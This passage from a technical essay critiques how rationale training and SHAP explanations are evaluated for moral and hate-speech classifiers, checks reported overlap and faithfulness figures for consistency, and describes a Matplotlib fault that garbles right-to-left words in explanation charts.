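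Overlap measures plausibility, although the abstract presents the higher overlap as better faithfulness. The two measures of faithfulness, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, gave mixed results. For hate speech, comprehensiveness got worse, because removing the highlighted words lowered the probability less than before, but sufficiency improved, because those words alone preserved it better. For moral labels, comprehensiveness improved and sufficiency hardly changed. SMRA brought the highlighted words closer to the ones people marked, but those words did not clearly explain the prediction better.

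Some of the overlap figures also can't be right as printed. A comment with a Jaccard overlap of .5 or less has a token-level F1 of at most .67. If only 23.5% of comments have an overlap above .5, the average F1 can't be higher than about .75, but the table lists .966 for moral labels after training.

Another result is a reason not to rely on overlap at all, since a model can apparently highlight the words people marked and still fail to use them well. Without SMRA, mBERT classified only 53% of the hate-speech comments correctly, little better than chance on balanced data. Yet its token-level F1 with the human rationales was .883, higher than the .846 of BERTimbau, which classified 90% correctly.

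### Rationale training in CHARM

CHARM uses rationales in a way that connects them more directly to the prediction. Its rationale probabilities come from a selector that Fu and Rizoiu first train on MFTCXplain. An extra penalty on differences between neighbouring tokens encourages it to select whole phrases. CHARM then mixes the selector's weights with its ordinary attention weights:

*a* = (1 − α) *a*_base + α *a*_rationale

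CHARM learns α during training, and the weights *a* determine how much each token contributes to the vector from which it predicts the labels. So a token that the selector favours has more influence on the prediction by design, unless α is close to zero.

Besides overlap and comprehensiveness, Fu and Rizoiu measured token-level F1, ranking and sufficiency for CHARM and the version without rationale training:

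| Measure on MFTCXplain | CHARM | Without rationale training |
|---|---|---|
| IoU F1 | .62 | .14 |
| Token-level F1 | .63 | .12 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | .60 | .42 |
| Comprehensiveness | .25 | .04 |
| Sufficiency | .02 | .20 |

IoU is another name for Jaccard overlap. The printed formula averages it over tweets, but a tweet's Jaccard overlap is never higher than its token-level F1, so the average can't be .14 when the average F1 is .12. The figures fit the other common definition of IoU, the share of tweets with an overlap above .5, which Vargas and colleagues also use.

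Both measures of faithfulness improved clearly, unlike in the SMRA results. The size of the improvement depends on how the version without rationale training picks its words, since an untrained selector would choose more or less at random. Ordinary attributions for both versions, such as SHAP values, would show whether rationale training changed the evidence the classifier uses or mainly gave it a working selector.

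The labels show little evidence of a large change. Removing rationale training lowered the F1 from .67 to .60 on the psychology vignettes and from .72 to .68 on tweets from the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, but did not change it on news or rules of thumb. The AUC fell by at most .01 on any dataset, so the model ranked texts almost equally well with and without rationales. Most of the difference in F1 probably comes from where the thresholds were set.

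### Why a mismatch is ambiguous

When SHAP selects "Baltimore" and the annotator does not, the classifier may be relying on the wrong word, or the SHAP value may be misleading, for example because the classifier reacts oddly to masked fragments. Another annotator might also have marked "sold out Baltimore", because a betrayal needs a victim. With that rationale, the threshold of .10 in the earlier table would give an F1 of 1 instead of .80, even though the classifier and the SHAP values are unchanged.

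An auditor can check each possibility separately. Swapping words tests the classifier, and repeating the SHAP analysis with another mask and more model runs tests the attribution. A second annotator who has not seen the SHAP values can help show whether the rationale is in doubt. More than one cause can apply to the same tweet.

A good match between attributions and the words people mark can also be misleading. Annotators tend to notice insults and accusations, and these words often have high attributions. The annotators' list and the list of high-attribution words can therefore agree on them even if the classifier also relies on a name that is on neither list.

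### Trigger words in false positives

Rationales help least when a classifier wrongly assigns a label, because the annotators had no reason to mark words for a label they rejected. In these cases, auditors have to judge the words SHAP highlights themselves.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Dhara and Sheth, 2026) applied SHAP to a RoBERTa classifier that detects toxic comments on news sites. The classifier was right on 94% of 4,000 test comments, but 118 of the 314 comments it flagged were not toxic according to the dataset, and it missed 120 that were. In some of the false positives, SHAP attributed the prediction mostly to a single trigger word, such as a swear word or a political term. One example is a sarcastic comment about "Lady" Hillary looking down on the "deplorable masses".

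Dhara and Sheth conclude that the classifier relies too much on isolated words. This is plausible, but SHAP also concentrated the credit on a few words in a toxic comment that the classifier labeled correctly, so concentration alone does not identify an error. Integrated Gradients spread the credit over more words, and without a deletion test it is unclear which method describes the classifier better. Dhara and Sheth chose representative cases and did not count how many of the 118 false positives followed the pattern.

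The dataset's labels add further doubt. A comment counts as toxic if its toxicity score is at least .5, so a comment scoring .45 is a false positive if the classifier flags it. Some of the 118 false positives may be comments on which reasonable readers would disagree.

Negation can cause a similar problem for moral classifiers. Vargas and colleagues quote a Brazilian comment saying that the people are no longer stupid, which the dataset labels as not hateful. If a classifier flagged it and SHAP highlighted "stupid", an auditor could test the explanation by deleting the negation. An unchanged score would suggest that the negation had no effect. A higher score would show that the negation had lowered the original score, but not enough to avoid the error.

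### Garbled charts in right-to-left scripts

A more basic obstacle to comparing SHAP values with the Persian rationales by eye is that the charts may garble the words. Persian is written from right to left, and its letters change shape as they join. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, found that the standard charts for SHAP and LIME can display Persian, Arabic and Urdu words with their letters reversed and disconnected. Hebrew letters do not join, so the main problem there is the reversed order. The charts also lay out their bars and labels from left to right.

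To measure the damage, Zia and Malik drew 200 words in each language, ran text-recognition software on the images, and compared the output with the original words. The character error rate is the number of corrections needed divided by the length of the original, so 0 means no errors. With the default settings, it ranged from .82 to .98 across the four languages, which means the software recovered little of the text.

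The fault is in Matplotlib, the Python library that draws the charts, and does not affect the SHAP values. It also does not affect overlap scores if the auditor computes them from the stored text. The study's classifiers were simple models based on word counts, but the same fault would affect chart labels for a transformer, since Matplotlib only receives text and numbers.

The newer Matplotlib 3.11.0 displays Persian and Arabic correctly by default, but many users had already adopted a workaround that joins and reverses the letters before drawing them. The new version reverses them again, so code that used to produce readable Persian labels can produce garbled ones after an update, without an error message. For Urdu, the workaround already failed before this update, with an error rate of .998. Zia and Malik offer a package that draws the words correctly under both versions but keeps the left-to-right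 layout.

If an auditor who can't read Persian translates the tweets and explains the English versions, the classifier will score different words, and the explanation will no longer describe its behaviour on the original text. Translation can also change the labels. When Vargas and colleagues translated their Portuguese comments into English, GPT-4o mini's F1 for hate speech fell from .86 to .74. It is safer to compute the SHAP values on the Persian text, have a Persian reader check a few chart labels against the stored words, and add translations only as notes.
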